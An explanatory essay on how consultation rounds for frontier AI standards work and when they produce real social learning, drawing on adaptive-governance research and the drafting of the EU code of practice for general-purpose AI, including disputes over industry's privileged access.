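# Consultation and learning in the making of frontier AI standards

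## What a consultation on frontier AI standards is, and what counts as learning

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. A frontier AI standard is a shared, written specification of what the developers of those models should do or show. It might specify which dangerous abilities they should test for before release, or what they should report after an accident and to whom. The drafters of a standard usually publish a version, receive responses from companies, officials, researchers and campaigners, and then revise it. One such cycle is called a consultation round.

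Several kinds of organisation write standards. Expert committees write them at standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Public agencies also contribute. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, issues voluntary guidance for companies. In the EU, independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice that sets out how providers (firms that develop a model and put it on the market) can meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Governments sometimes write a standard together, as with the 2019 AI Principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Steering AI's Future*, call these principles the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Developers also write their own safety policies. A policy that binds one company is not yet a standard, because other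 companies don't share it, but people drafting standards often borrow from such policies.

### Why drafters have to ask

A drafter working alone would not know enough, because the companies hold most of the technical evidence. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, attribute this to the cost of computing, which keeps most universities from working on the largest models. They add that expert knowledge of the field can go out of date within months. The companies also have their own interests, so a drafter cannot simply accept what they say.

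Officials have the authority to make a text binding, or to accept that a firm that follows it has met its legal duties. Outside researchers can check what the companies report. People who use the models, or who lose work or money because of them, know about harms that never show up in a developer's tests. They also have views about which risks are worth running, a question that more testing will not settle.

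Leaving people out can do serious harm. *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, 2003), a review of how people manage shared resources, describes the collapse of Canada's northern cod. Through the 1980s, government scientists estimated that the stock was rebuilding, and officials set generous catch limits based on these estimates. Inshore fishers doubted the estimates because the fish they caught were getting smaller. The scientists had calibrated their assessments to landings from offshore boats and ignored what the inshore fishers were seeing. The stock collapsed, and the government banned all fishing for northern cod.

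Dietz and colleagues give compliance as a second reason to consult. In Maine, officials regulated ground fish with models that fishers did not believe, and compliance was fairly low. Lobster fishers, who had strongly influenced the state's rules through their own institutions, followed them. Two fisheries are a small sample, and Dietz and colleagues doubt that the rules explain the later boom in lobster. Still, it is plausible that people follow rules more readily when they find the reasoning credible. The comparison with AI is imperfect because inshore fishers had knowledge but little power, whereas the large AI developers have plenty of both.

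### One round, step by step

Perset and colleagues sort engagement by depth. Governments can inform people (blogs, social media updates), consult them (public consultations, open discussions) or collaborate with them in standing bodies. A consultation round is in the middle category, though a good one also includes some collaboration. In an invented example, the drafters want developers to find out whether a new model can help someone break into computer systems.

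1. The drafters write a clause: developers should test each model for this ability once, before release.
2. They publish the clause with a deadline and a few pointed questions. Is one test enough? Who should see the result?
3. Respondents answer in writing or at meetings. A developer points out that customers will connect the model to new software tools after release, and that its ability may rise when they do. A university group sends measurements of this. A campaigner wants the results made public. A small firm objects to the price.
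4. Staff sort the answers by clause and separate claims of fact (ability rises after release) from demands (publish the results), because evidence can settle a claim of fact and cannot settle a demand.
5. The drafters decide each point. They may accept it, reject it, accept part of it, or put it off until somebody has better evidence.
6. They publish a second draft with their reasons. Developers should now test before release, and again whenever the tools around the model change substantially.

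Then another round begins, or the text goes to whoever has the power to adopt it.

### Adaptive governance, from forests to AI

Doing this repeatedly, including after the rule is in force, is a form of adaptive governance, in which people act under uncertainty, monitor the result and revise the rule. The idea comes from ecosystem management, where confident plans often backfired. In Canada, foresters sprayed insecticide against the spruce budworm, a pest of conifers. This saved the forest industry and many jobs, but years of spraying left the forest more vulnerable to outbreaks.

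In 1978 the ecologist C.S. Holling edited *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*, a book on how to do environmental assessment better. *Expect the Unexpected* (1979), from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Austria, summarises it for executives. The method alternates workshops with research. In the model timetable, a programme manager picks a core group of about four people in January. The group runs workshops with some fifteen specialists in February, April and September, and the specialists do fieldwork in between. At each workshop the participants add their findings to a computer model of the ecosystem and use it to compare policies. The agency gets its report in December, and the participants meet again later to see how the policy is working. People with conflicting interests attend from the start, and the leader does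 not seek consensus at first.

The core group sketches the problem by itself in January, but the first workshop defines it from scratch, and the group shows its sketch only if the discussion falters. Drafters of standards, by contrast, normally turn the problem into clauses before respondents see it. IIASA counted some 30 trials of Holling's approach since 1974 and judged that they proved it useful, but the institute had helped to develop the approach, so its judgment was not independent.

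Dietz and colleagues, writing 25 years after Holling, preferred "governance" to "management" because they wanted to convey how hard control is, and how much of the work is reconciling people who differ in values, power and information. They argue that rules should be revisable because some current beliefs are wrong, conditions change, and people find ways round whatever rule is in force. A fixed rule therefore depends too much on current knowledge. They concede that a system built for change may do worse in the short run. Their most useful example for a drafter of standards is a 1994 US regulation on the by-products of disinfecting drinking water. The negotiators reached an interim agreement that included collecting new information and using it to reconsider the rule.

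Folke, Hahn and colleagues (2005), in *Adaptive Governance of Social-Ecological Systems*, put more weight on relationships. They emphasise networks of people who draw on different kinds of knowledge, individuals who provide leadership and trust, and "bridging organizations" that make it easier to collaborate and resolve conflicts. The short definition in Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Insight #3 Adaptive governance* (2016) also emphasises connecting actors and institutions at several levels under uncertainty and surprise. In frontier AI, the consultation's organiser is the natural candidate for the bridging role.

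Reuel and Undheim applied the idea to generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code. They describe traditional AI governance as slow, static and limited to a few actors, and they want governance that is fast, adaptable and open to many. Their main example is the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal sorted AI into tiers of risk, but general-purpose models fitted none of them because the harm depends on what people later build with the models. Legislators had to add provisions for them partway through the legislative process. Reuel and Undheim argue that if such models had come into wide use after the Act was passed, it might have been largely ineffective against them.

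In Reuel and Undheim's scheme, governments, industry, academics, civil society and citizens govern together. All of them share lessons, monitor and adapt, and academics and civil society also challenge the system. Reuel and Undheim want committees inside government whose permanent official members invite outside experts to review technical progress. They want legislators to schedule rounds of revision in advance and to provide a shorter legal route for new requirements that the committees recommend. They acknowledge that quick revision can leave gaps in oversight and too little time for analysis, that companies struggle to plan around rules that keep changing, and that industry may capture the process. To address these problems, they suggest fixed review periods, phased changes with published reasons, and slower periods of analysis and public consultation within the fast cycle.

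Reuel and Undheim proposed this but did not test it, and older research gives some reason to doubt it. Dietz and colleagues concluded that people govern a shared resource more easily when monitoring is cheap and when technology and social conditions change at a moderate rate, and that long-lived local arrangements often fail when change is rapid. Frontier AI is expensive to monitor and changes quickly. A fixed rule is therefore likely to become outdated, but a revisable rule may not keep up either.

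### What counts as learning

In the invented example, the drafters first required one test before release, then added another after each substantial change of tools. The university's measurements may have convinced them that a model's ability rises after release. Or the developers may have accepted repeat testing, without changing their minds about anything, because the drafters dropped a plan for outside audits. A minister may also have pressed for the change. The text would be the same in each case, so a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether anyone learned.

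The most useful definition here comes from Reed, Evely and colleagues (2010), in *What is Social Learning?*. They were responding to research on natural resources in which the term had become so loose that it could cover almost any social process. For learning to count as social, on their account, three things have to be true:

- The people involved have changed their understanding. The change can be shallow, such as remembering a new fact, or as deep as a new view of the world.
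- The change has gone beyond those individuals and taken hold in a wider social unit or a community of practice, meaning a group of people who do the same kind of work together.
- It came about through interaction between people in a social network, whether they talked face to face or used some other medium.

In short, social learning is a change of understanding that comes about through interaction and spreads beyond the individuals who took part.

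The requirement that learning spread is the hardest to meet in practice. A workshop on AI testing might bring together one person from each of a dozen organisations. These people are delegates from a dozen communities of practice rather than members of one, and an engineer who changes their mind at the workshop still has to persuade colleagues at home. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how organisations learn, made a similar point in 1978. They wrote that unless a discovery enters the organisation's memory, "the individual will have learned but the organization will not have done so" (quoted in the reference article *Chris Argyris*).

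The requirement of interaction excludes some real learning. If every developer reads the same accident report and independently draws the same conclusion, they have all learned, but not socially. Similarly, Reed and colleagues count a mass media campaign that changes a whole society's understanding as social learning only if the message also passes from person to person.

Participation in a consultation is weak evidence of learning. Reed and colleagues found many projects whose organisers described the mere participation of stakeholders (the people and organisations that a decision affects) as social learning. The organisers rarely had any evidence that anyone had learned. The number of comments a consultation receives also measures only participation. More contact does not guarantee more learning either, because power affects what people learn. AI developers hold most of the evidence, so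 other participants may learn mainly what the developers choose to show them.

People bargain when they move towards agreement by trading concessions, without changing their beliefs. The developers who accepted repeat testing to escape outside audits were bargaining. This is a legitimate way to reach agreement. Dietz and colleagues regard conflict as inherent in decisions where people differ sharply in power and values. When people want different things, a trade may be the best result available. But a bargain tends to last only as long as the balance of power behind it, and nobody learns more about the models from it.

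A firm complies when it does what a rule requires, whatever it thinks of the rule, so it can comply without learning. Reed and colleagues point out that money can also produce the same behaviour as social learning without any learning. Their example of social learning is the decline of drink-driving, which was partly due to legal penalties. Public campaigns also changed what drivers' friends and families believed, so that offenders felt ashamed. Counting drunk drivers alone would not show how much of the decline was due to the penalties.

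A joint study of the Mississippi is harder to classify. Dietz and colleagues describe how army engineers, wildlife officials, landowners, environmental groups and academics all contributed to a computer model of the river and tested it against historical data. Most of them came to trust the model, the group agreed on management options, and the resulting policies provoked far less conflict than before. Trust in the model looks like a change of understanding, but a good bargain would also produce agreement and reduce conflict. Dietz and colleagues do not say whether the landowners' neighbours came to trust the model.

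Political pressure can also change a text. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue that regulators should build learning into every stage of a rule's life. They also recount that in autumn 2025 the European Commission announced it would revise the AI Act, which had not yet fully come into force, and that commentators attributed the decision to the influence of the Trump Administration. Pressure and good reasons can coincide, but if the commentators were right, the decision is poor evidence that European officials had learned something about AI.

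### How deep a change goes

Argyris and Schön classified learning by what people are prepared to question. Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, gives the example of a thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Turning the heat on and off to hold that temperature is single-loop learning, because it corrects errors without changing the setting. Double-loop learning would mean questioning whether the room should be kept at 68 degrees. People in an organisation do this when they reopen the objectives and policies behind their work.

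Argyris thought that most organisations suppress double-loop learning, often without realising it. He describes the top managers of a large newspaper, who competed with one another and blamed their troubles on an unclear structure and loose financial information. They got a new structure and a new financial system. A year later some errors had gone, but the harder ones had become more difficult to tackle because the new system hid the managers' rivalry. The evidence for his general claim is limited, since *Chris Argyris* notes that he and his associates did the vast bulk of the research on the theory. The worry still applies to consultations. Respondents who are asked "one test or two?" will mostly answer that question, and few will ask whether developers should be the ones to run the test. Holling's technique of withholding the organisers' sketch of the problem is one way to get such questions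 raised.

The political scientist Peter Hall (1993), in *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*, looks at changes in policy rather than in people. He separates a policy's goals, the instruments that serve them, and the settings of those instruments. If the goal is to relieve poverty in old age, a pension is an instrument and its size is the setting. A first-order change alters only the setting. A second-order change alters the instrument but keeps the goal. A third-order change alters the goals, along with the instruments and settings. Hall's cases come from British economic policy between 1970 and 1989. Routine budget adjustments were first-order changes, the new system of cash limits on public spending in 1976 was second-order, and the move from Keynesian to monetarist economics was third-order.

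A compute threshold, a rule that applies to models trained with more than a stated number of computing operations, is a good test case. Under the AI Act, providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations face extra duties, because legislators took that much computing as a sign that a model could pose large-scale risks. The figure is a total for the whole of training, and Article 51 lets the Commission amend it. Reuel and Undheim get both points wrong, describing the figure as a speed in operations per second and writing that the Act contains no provision for updating it.

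Raising the number to 10^26 would be a first-order change. If the drafters decided that computing had become a poor guide to danger, they might instead apply the duties to any model that scored above a certain level on tests of dangerous abilities. That would be a second-order change, because they would still be trying to catch the same models for the same reason. A third-order change would alter the rule's purpose. For example, legislators might decide that the rule should curb the market power of the largest developers. They would then need new measures and new numbers, since tests of dangerous abilities are a poor measure of market power.

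Evidence is less decisive at each higher order of change. Respondents with good data on recent models can help settle where to set the threshold, but they are much less likely to settle what the rule is for. Hall argues that each paradigm, the framework of ideas that policymakers take for granted, includes its own account of how the world works, so supporters of rival paradigms often cannot agree on what evidence would decide between them. The choice becomes more political than scientific and depends on who has authority and resources, though failures that the old framework cannot explain help to weaken it. Drafters who work under a statute also rarely have the power to change its purpose. The Commission can change the AI Act's threshold by itself, but only legislators can give the Act a new aim.

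Hall's first and third orders of change correspond to single-loop and double-loop learning. Changing the number in a computing threshold is single-loop learning, if anyone learned at all, and rethinking the purpose is double-loop. Replacing the computing threshold with another test could be either, depending on whether the drafters reconsidered what they were trying to catch.

Hall also uses the phrase "social learning", but defines it differently. Under Hall's definition, policymakers learn when they deliberately try to change a policy's aims or methods in response to past experience or new information, so a ministry can learn in private. Reed and colleagues' definition requires interaction and a change of understanding that spreads, and people can meet it even if the text does not change. Their definition is better for judging a consultation, and Hall's orders of change can then describe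 how far any change in the text went.

Neither definition requires learning to lead to improvement. In a footnote, which appears on the web page *Social Learning*, Hall remarks that governments can learn the wrong lessons, much as a child can pick up bad habits. If the developers in the invented example had convinced the drafters that one test before release is enough, and the drafters had gone home and convinced their colleagues, that would also have been social learning.

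## Choosing a venue and deciding who takes part

The organiser of a consultation has to pick a venue first, and the choice goes a long way towards settling who will take part. An international standards committee gives votes to countries, so a campaign group with excellent evidence has no vote of its own. A government agency will accept a comment from anybody, but nobody outside the agency votes at all. These are the main options for a frontier AI standard:

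| Venue | Usual time | Who writes and who decides | What outsiders can read | Main attraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal standards committee (ISO, CEN-CENELEC) | 18 to 36 months at ISO; about six years on average for a European standard | Experts from national delegations write; national standards bodies vote | A late draft, then the finished standard, often for a fee | Backing from many countries and, in the EU, legal effect |
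| Code drafted by appointed experts (the EU code of practice) | About nine months for the EU code | Independent chairs write; officials approve | Successive drafts | Speed, with room for many participants |
| Agency request for comment (NIST) | A month or two for comments, then revision | Agency staff write and decide; anyone may comment | The draft and usually the comments | Cheap to enter |
| Industry forum (Frontier Model Forum, MLCommons) | No fixed timetable | Members write and decide | Finished reports and tests | Closeness to the models |

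### How the venues work

ISO drafts its AI standards in a joint committee with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, count 45 participating countries and 25 observers, with one vote per country. One of their interviewees thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months to feel comfortable taking part, which is as long as ISO's quickest standards take to write. ISO and the IEC charge for most of their standards. They typically revise them every five years, although *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out that a committee can start a revision at any time.

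The European committee on AI, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), belongs to two regional standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Its working groups write a draft, anyone may comment on it in a public enquiry, and the national bodies then vote. If the European Commission then approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a firm following it complies with the matching part of the AI Act.

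The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the first to reach the Official Journal, on quality management, did so about three and a half years later. That standard covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in education or the workplace, rather than frontier models as such. Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026) describes an October 2026 Commission proposal to cut the average time for a European standard from about six years to four. Even four years is longer than ChatGPT had been available when the Commission made the proposal.

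Delays like these led EU legislators to choose a code of practice for general-purpose models. According to Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, formal standardisation did not suit the AI Act's short timetable. Independent experts chaired the working groups and published the code in July 2025, after nine months. Participants could comment but not vote, so the chairs did not have to reach consensus. But the code is voluntary, and the chairs needed companies to sign it, which gave the largest providers some informal veto power.

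Responding to an agency's request for comment takes only the time needed to write the response. But respondents mostly address the agency rather than one another, so any learning is likely to be limited to the staff who read the comments. NIST has tried a variant called "zero drafts", in which stakeholders help prepare an early text that then goes to a formal committee. Roberts and Ziosi would like standards bodies to use it more. Some of the civil society people they interviewed were sceptical of such schemes and thought only full participation would give them meaningful influence.

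Industry forums include the Frontier Model Forum, which was founded by leading developers and publishes technical reports, and MLCommons, an engineering consortium that produces benchmarks (shared tests for comparing models). These forums are quick and work closely with the companies that hold the evidence. Some frontier developers prefer them to ISO, and Roberts and Ziosi heard that OpenAI, for example, was largely absent there. The forums' drawback is that members choose what to study and publish.

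No venue is fast, expert and widely trusted at once. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* rates three possible groupings of countries on these qualities. A globally inclusive committee scores high on legitimacy but low on responsiveness and expertise. A small group of like-minded governments scores high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy. A group that includes both the US and China scores high on expertise and medium on the other two. These ratings are judgments, but they fit what has happened in Europe so far.

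### Settled and unsettled questions

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people about fairness in large language models. Some write standards, and others work for rival organisations or decide whether to adopt standards in government and business. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that ISO and similar bodies should handle "trailing-edge" questions, where good practice is well established, and leave "leading-edge" technical questions to quicker organisations such as industry consortia and governments' AI safety institutes.

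A standard might require developers to evaluate a model by a certain procedure, while a separate, linked specification would identify the benchmark to use. When the benchmark went out of date, the specification could change while the standard stayed the same.

Their case rests partly on speed and partly on the need for consensus, which is hard to reach when a question depends on values. A US rule of thumb treats hiring as possibly discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most favoured group's rate. One interviewee said a standard built on this rule would be illegal to use in the UK. Some interviewees said wider participation also made agreement harder, because many participants could not attend consistently, and new members joined the discussions and reopened points on which the committee had nearly agreed.

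Roberts and Ziosi considered two other remedies. New organisations could replace the formal bodies, as happened with internet standards. They think the formal bodies still have a role, though, because governments already rely on them and their certification processes are established. ISO could also use its fast-track procedures more often, but these would weaken the scrutiny that gives an ISO standard its authority and would still be slower than a consortium.

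They do not present fairness as representative of every AI problem. The argument about speed is probably even stronger for frontier risks, where tests of dangerous abilities are new and change often. The division's weakness is that it could put the most important decisions in the least open venue. Suppose a standard requires developers to test whether a model can help someone break into computer systems. The specification would then set the test and perhaps the score that counts as dangerous. A company could accept almost any standard if it and its competitors wrote the specification. Roberts and Ziosi worry that ISO's fast-track procedures invite corporate capture, and that worry applies at least as much to a consortium of the companies themselves. Their proposed partnerships between the two kinds of body would help only if the formal committee could send a bad specification back.

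In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) are more optimistic about private standards bodies. They argue that the best realistic way to govern AI is through voluntary standards, developed by consensus in an open process with many kinds of participant. Ideal governance would be democratic, expert, precise and fast, but these qualities conflict. For instance, democratic checks take time, and detailed rules go out of date. No institution could meet this ideal, so it is unfair to reject standards for falling short of it. Mueller and Yoo instead compare standards with ordinary government regulation.

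Mueller and Yoo prefer standards because the people who write them work closest to the technology and can respond quickly when it changes. They also argue that standards cross borders more easily than laws do, and that voluntary adoption lets rival standards compete so users can see which works best. They concede that nobody has to follow a voluntary standard, that the process may lack democratic legitimacy and that industry may capture it, but they believe careful design and government support can keep these problems in check.

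Part of the disagreement over how fast standards bodies work is only apparent. Mueller and Yoo compare them with legislatures, while Roberts and Ziosi compare them with consortia, and a standards body can be faster than a legislature but slower than a consortium. Mueller and Yoo also count some industry consortia as standards bodies.

They differ more seriously over what the internet's history shows. Mueller and Yoo find the standards for the internet, mobile networks and encryption encouraging. Roberts and Ziosi reply, in effect, that internet companies needed common standards because their products would not have worked together without them. A safety standard for AI mainly protects other people, and a developer that ignores it can still sell its model. This seems the better argument, and it means that pressure to follow the standard has to come from outside, whether through law, customers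 or reputation.

Europe's experience also casts some doubt on the claim about speed. The AI Act took a little over three years from proposal to entry into force, and JTC 21 took slightly longer from the Commission's request to its first cited standard. But JTC 21 is an imperfect test of Mueller and Yoo's model, because the Commission orders its work and reviews the result.

Some critics want public officials to write the contested parts of standards themselves. Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw want the European Commission to preside over politically divisive digital standards and issue them as "common specifications", according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The AI Act allows common specifications when standardisation fails. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints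 about EU institutions, that it had no plans to issue any for the moment, though it was concerned about JTC 21's delays.

### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and the Commission says that even the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, searched online, largely on LinkedIn, for people who said they were involved and found 143 (*Bias baked in*, 2025). Of these, 55% worked for corporations (54 people) or consultancies (24), 16% came from universities and think tanks, and 9% came from civil society.

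The Commission gave the Ombudsman a different account, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. But two months before the questionnaire, it had acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority.

Neither figure is very reliable. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts JTC 21 at more than 300 experts, so the campaigners found fewer than half of them. Company staff and consultants may also be more likely than others to list their committee work on LinkedIn. The questionnaire's results are on the members' platform, the Commission's reply gives no response rate, and "independents" may include consultants whom Corporate Europe Observatory counted separately. Both figures could be right, because the campaigners found only 78 people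 from corporations and consultancies. In a committee of 300, such people would be a minority if they made up fewer than 72 of the 157 members the campaigners missed.

Headcounts also don't show how participants gain influence. A company with offices in several countries can pay to join several national standards bodies and seek a place in each delegation. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had raised their hands to voice similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. An interviewee in Roberts and Ziosi's study contrasted well-paid specialists who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Companies with an internal policy can also offer it as a starting text when the committee has no draft.

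Industry does not hold all the important positions, though. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the JTC 21 working group on risk management and quality management. ANEC, a consumer organisation, has experts in every working group. The EU helps to pay for this, giving ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, not just AI.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had not made the process open or balanced enough. The group wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objected that members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that this requirement would exclude AI providers and their technical knowledge. This is a fair objection to adopting all of the rules, but a much weaker objection to publishing participants' employers, since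 a committee can disclose a conflict without expelling anyone. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration in November 2026, but encouraged the Commission to use its powers to make the standards bodies more transparent.

### Separate workshops for providers

The EU code looked far more open. Most accounts say that about 1,000 stakeholders took part, but *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, reports that over 1,000 expressed interest and nearly 400 organisations were approved. Just over 30 of those organisations, the model providers, were listed for separate workshops with the chairs. Fifteen of the providers were US companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI.

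The remaining 350 or so organisations attended plenaries and working group meetings, where they had few ways to interact. They had to submit questions in advance through Slido, an online platform where participants could vote for each other's questions. The AI Office, the Commission body that organised the code, normally took the top ten, though some participants said it sometimes sidestepped controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves and had no chat. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights organisation, said they could respond to speakers only with emojis.

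Participants could comment on the drafts in writing as well as through emojis. But they had short deadlines, and sometimes had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it. The organisers had promised to share minutes from the provider workshops and, according to several participants, did not. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants and never got one, so she wrote down names from the screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies.

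The choice of contractors added to the suspicion. Three outside organisations, Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, helped run the process. Insiders said the contractors also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. All three had commercial or membership ties to large technology companies. An expert on conflicts of interest told the investigators that such ties were not illegal but could be a problem for democratic legitimacy.

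These findings come from campaigners against corporate lobbying, who relied partly on anonymous interviews, and the Commission did not respond before publication. Still, the complaints about procedure are specific and would be easy to disprove if false.

The strongest criticism came as the drafting ended. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025), Nemitz and Oueslati accused the Commission of holding bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and showing only them the latest version of the text. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, and Oueslati works at The Future Society, an AI governance organisation. They argued that some officials had come to treat big companies' signatures as the measure of success, and that companies could therefore win concessions by threatening not to sign. Months before the text was final, Meta announced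 that it would not sign, which suggests that its decision had little to do with the final wording. *Regulating AI Agents* repeats the charge of privileged access, but it cites Nemitz and Oueslati's article and shares an author with it, so it is not independent confirmation.

The providers also had a case, made most fully in *The AIA Code of Practice* (Padova and Thess, 2024). Two lawyers wrote the paper for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, before drafting of the code began. They argue that providers understand their technology best and know which rules are workable. The AI Office was only a few months old and had yet to recruit many of its planned 140 staff. Providers would also have to carry out whatever the code required. Because the code was voluntary, they could decline to join and rely on their own compliance arrangements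 if the process or the text put them off.

Padova and Thess point to codes of conduct under the EU's data protection law as a warning. Six years after that law took effect, regulators had approved only two transnational codes and six national ones, and legal commentators suggested that high costs and burdensome procedures were to blame. Padova and Thess also read the AI Act as giving providers the leading role, because the AI Office may invite them to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others may "support" the process. *Regulating AI Agents* reads the Act the same way, though it is much less sympathetic to industry.

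Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the workshops could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act did not oblige the organisers to include civil society at all. Google, however, complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed developers in the process.

Providers' knowledge is a good reason to hold workshops for them. Their engineers can explain whether a test is feasible, and they may speak more freely without an audience of several hundred. But their expertise does not settle how much risk the public should bear. The other argument, that providers must carry out the code and may refuse to sign it, is about bargaining power, and organisers should recognise that. Neither argument justifies keeping the minutes from everyone else. If the chairs had published each workshop's main claims, with trade secrets removed, a university laboratory could have challenged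 a company that called a test impossible.

Political scientists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own interests. The 2024 paper *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande, predates the EU code and examines this problem through interviews about AI companies' influence on policy. Interviews can show how insiders believe influence works, but not which clause of a standard changed because of it.

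### Signs that a participant list will limit learning

An organiser can look for most of these problems before the first meeting:

- **Employers are missing from the list.** Without them, nobody can tell whether seven similar comments are seven observations or one company's position. Consultants should name the clients they are working for.
- **Nobody on the list has run the relevant tests.** If frontier developers and AI safety institutes both stay away, a committee may still write sensible management procedures, but it will be guessing at the technical details.
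- **Only the companies can judge the companies' claims.** Someone else needs enough expertise and access to disagree when a developer says that a requirement is too expensive. Safety institutes are obvious candidates, but Roberts and Ziosi found that their links with formal standards committees appeared weak.
- **The groups will never meet.** A list can be perfectly balanced while the developers talk in one room and their critics in another. Social learning requires interaction, so the organiser should plan at least some joint sessions, or pass each group's evidence to the other in time for a reply.
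- **Some participants have almost no time.** Many civil society organisations relied on one or two people to follow the whole EU code. It is worth asking how many hours each participant can spare, and paying those who cannot otherwise attend.
- **Some participants arrive after the main choices are made.** Civil society got its own workshop on the EU code only after the third draft. By then, van der Geest recalled, the organisers were saying that only minor changes were possible.

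## Running successive drafts: the EU code for general-purpose AI

The AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the EU code, three months before providers' duties began. In that time the AI Office had to find participants, and the drafters had to publish three versions and read hundreds of written submissions.

Like the Act, the code has two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model and respect EU copyright law. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the large-scale dangers those models pose. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of models in this second tier. A company that accepts the code is called a signatory.

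### The timetable

The AI Office at first leaned towards drafting the code behind closed doors, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It opened the process after public and political pressure. On 30 July 2024 it invited people to apply to take part, and it also consulted on what the code should contain. Around 1,000 people attended the opening plenary on 30 September. Caroli reports that more than two-thirds of participants were academics or individual experts, while 21% came from industry and 4% from model providers.

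Thirteen independent experts (five chairs and eight vice-chairs) led four working groups. Group 1 covered transparency and copyright, Group 2 risk assessment, Group 3 technical safeguards, and Group 4 how companies govern themselves. The chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Two of the vice-chairs contributed to research described earlier. Anka Reuel worked on the scheme for adaptive governance of generative AI, and Marta Ziosi worked on the interviews about ISO.

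| Text | Published | Written comments due | Days to comment | Days until the next text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening consultation | 30 July 2024 | 18 September 2024 | 50 | 57 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 | 21 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 | 55 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 | 102 |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | none | none | none |

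The drafters had three weeks to write a second draft in response to 354 submissions on the first. In the opening statement of the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they warned that a suggestion they had adopted might not survive to the final text, and that they might have left a passage unchanged only because they had not reached it. A participant whose comment had no effect could not tell whether the drafters had rejected it or not got round to it, so it made sense to send it again.

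When the second draft came out, the Commission expected the third in the week of 17 February, but it arrived about three weeks late. The final text missed the legal deadline by ten weeks and came out 23 days before the duties began.

The last revision was therefore the longest, and participants saw the least of it. The third draft was the last public version they could comment on, and the final text lacked the notes on changes that the drafters had attached to earlier versions. During this period, Nemitz and Oueslati accused the Commission of showing the latest wording only to a few large US companies. An organiser with a fixed number of weeks would do better to use more of them before the last public draft, or at least to publish a short list of late changes.

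### How participants could respond

Most participants responded through an online survey. The European Commission's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) asked respondents for their type of organisation, their working groups and the sections they wanted to comment on, which let the drafters sort answers by clause and type of respondent. The drafters received 427 submissions in the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, so participation fell only slightly between the two drafts.

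Each working group also met the chairs online in every round. Participants could speak, put questions to the chairs and answer the chairs' questions in polls, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), though some participants remember much less chance to speak. Model providers had separate workshops, the first on 23 October 2024, before there was a draft. The chairs also met members of the European Parliament and officials from the member states.

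The order of events mattered as much as the number of channels. In November the groups met in the week after the first draft appeared, and participants still had some days to send written comments. The January meetings ran from Monday 13 to Friday 17, but written comments were due on Wednesday 15. The company governance group met the chairs on Thursday and the copyright group on Friday, so both had to send their comments before they heard the chairs explain the text. Providers had their workshops the following week. In March the meetings again came before the deadline for written comments.

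Besides the late workshop for civil society, the chairs planned extra sessions for businesses that build on other companies' models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

### What changed from draft to draft

The following table sets out four provisions as they stood in each version.

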